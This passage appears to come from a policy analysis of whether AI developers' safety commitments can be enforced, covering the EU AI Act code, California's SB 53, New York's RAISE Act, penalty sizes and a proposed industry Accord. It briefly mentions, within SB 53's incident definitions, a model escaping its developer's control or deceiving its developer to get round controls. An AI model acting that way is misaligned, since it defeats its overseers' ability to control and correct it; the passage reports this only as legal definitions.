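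Investors may eventually have a stronger claim than campaigners, because they can more easily show that they lost money. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report that Duball cites. A company could be liable if it falsely told investors that its auditor had started work and the statement mattered to them. Statements of general principle carry less legal risk. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, largely because such codes express aspirations.

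Large customers could make a safety promise easier to enforce by putting it in a contract. A bank buying an AI service could require a copy of the auditor's report each year, with a right to cancel if it doesn't arrive. The bank would not need to prove deception or persuade a regulator to act.

### What signing the EU code gains

The EU's AI Act is the strongest law now backing developers' promises. A company that breaks the code of practice isn't fined for that alone, because the legal duties are in the Act. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the code, while a company that refused to sign has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also has to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

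Signing the code doesn't guarantee a company immunity or give it a legal presumption of compliance. Companies will get that presumption if they follow the EU's formal technical standards, once the EU has adopted them.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

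The duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", that would delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not the enforcement powers for general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer under these powers yet, but four months is a short time for a first case, especially as the Act allows officials to start with informal talks.

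### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law specifies what a framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors, but each company decides how strict its framework is.

The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the FTC, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for the first offence and doesn't have to show that a consumer would have cared.

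New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the deployment ban and cut the penalties.

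| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
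| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Penalties available from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 equals about 26 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days. A company that would gain $50 million by releasing a model before finishing a promised test would have little financial reason to fear one SB 53 penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. Several violations would add up, and a finding by the attorney general could also help other plaintiffs, but the law relies heavily on companies caring about their record.

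Whether a company has broken a promise can depend on how its framework is worded, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for a model with "High" hacking abilities. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over this or any other alleged breach of SB 53.

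The law's definition of a reportable incident also leaves gaps. It covers a model's escape from its developer's control if the escape causes death or injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on how the company judged that risk.

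SB 53 could still help people drafting a shared commitment. Each Accord signatory covered by the law could write the auditor promise into its SB 53 framework, which would let California enforce it. A company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

### Do companies promise less when a promise is enforceable?

A lawyer who expects a regulator to read every sentence will advise the company to make fewer and weaker commitments. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that countries often comply with treaties because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with an enforceable AI commitment could likewise mean that the companies had agreed to very little.

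Anthropic's conduct fits this account. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate compliance framework for that law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it dropped its promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, citing worry about careless rivals. The new law may also have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

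A company that publishes two documents can make cautious promises in the one that the law enforces and ambitious promises in the other. But SB 53's rule against misleading statements also applies outside the compliance document, so the company can't falsely claim to have met its goals even if it calls them voluntary.

The EU code is the best evidence that companies will sign commitments backed by law, since most of the large American developers signed it. But the AI Act applied to them whether or not they signed. Enforceability probably deters companies from signing a pledge more when refusing leaves them with no duties at all.

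The public may be better off even where penalties lead companies to promise less. Suppose a company makes ten voluntary promises and keeps five. If a penalty leads it to make only six but keep them all, the public gets one more kept promise and doesn't have to guess which promises the company will keep. The result would be worse if the four it dropped included the promise to stop a dangerous model.

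Promises to hire an auditor or publish a report by a certain date are the best candidates for enforcement because companies can fairly easily predict their cost. Keeping a promise to halt development at some future level of risk could cost billions, and a company that faced penalties for breaking it would probably set the threshold very high or refuse to make the promise. Drafters could keep promises to halt voluntary but add an enforceable duty to disclose, promptly and truthfully, whether the company has reached the threshold and what it did.

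### Should the Accord become law?

Reports differ on what the administration wants. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. But Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting, and Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the Accord. Without a published draft regulation, it is safer to assume that the Accord will stay voluntary for now.

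Londoño, of the Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step". People who share his hopes for self-regulation would probably want to see how the audits work before Congress writes the details into law. That is reasonable, since nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Accord, and a law written now might require the wrong kind of audit.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects self-regulation as a substitute for law. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. He thinks the harm from that race falls on the public. Liability would help with a weakness of the Accord that deadlines can't fix, because someone hurt by a model could claim compensation even if an auditor had approved the company's controls.

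Some state lawmakers have made a similar case for legislation. Nearly four weeks before the Accord, the sponsors of three state laws warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't reliably stop models from going rogue.

A federal law could strengthen or weaken the states' requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a frontier developer's proposal to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law and then override the states. That proposal would preserve the duty to publish a framework. If Congress instead overrode the states with a law based only on the Accord, the public could lose the published frameworks and safety reports that California now requires, because the Accord contains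 no promise to publish evidence. Critics who want the Accord in law should therefore also check which state requirements the bill would override.

Congress would also have to supply definitions that the signatories did without. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on how to regulate frontier AI but disagree on definitions and scope, and warns that such details have often delayed legislation. To fine a signatory, a court would need to know what counts as a "frontier model", what the company's controls must achieve and when the auditor must report.
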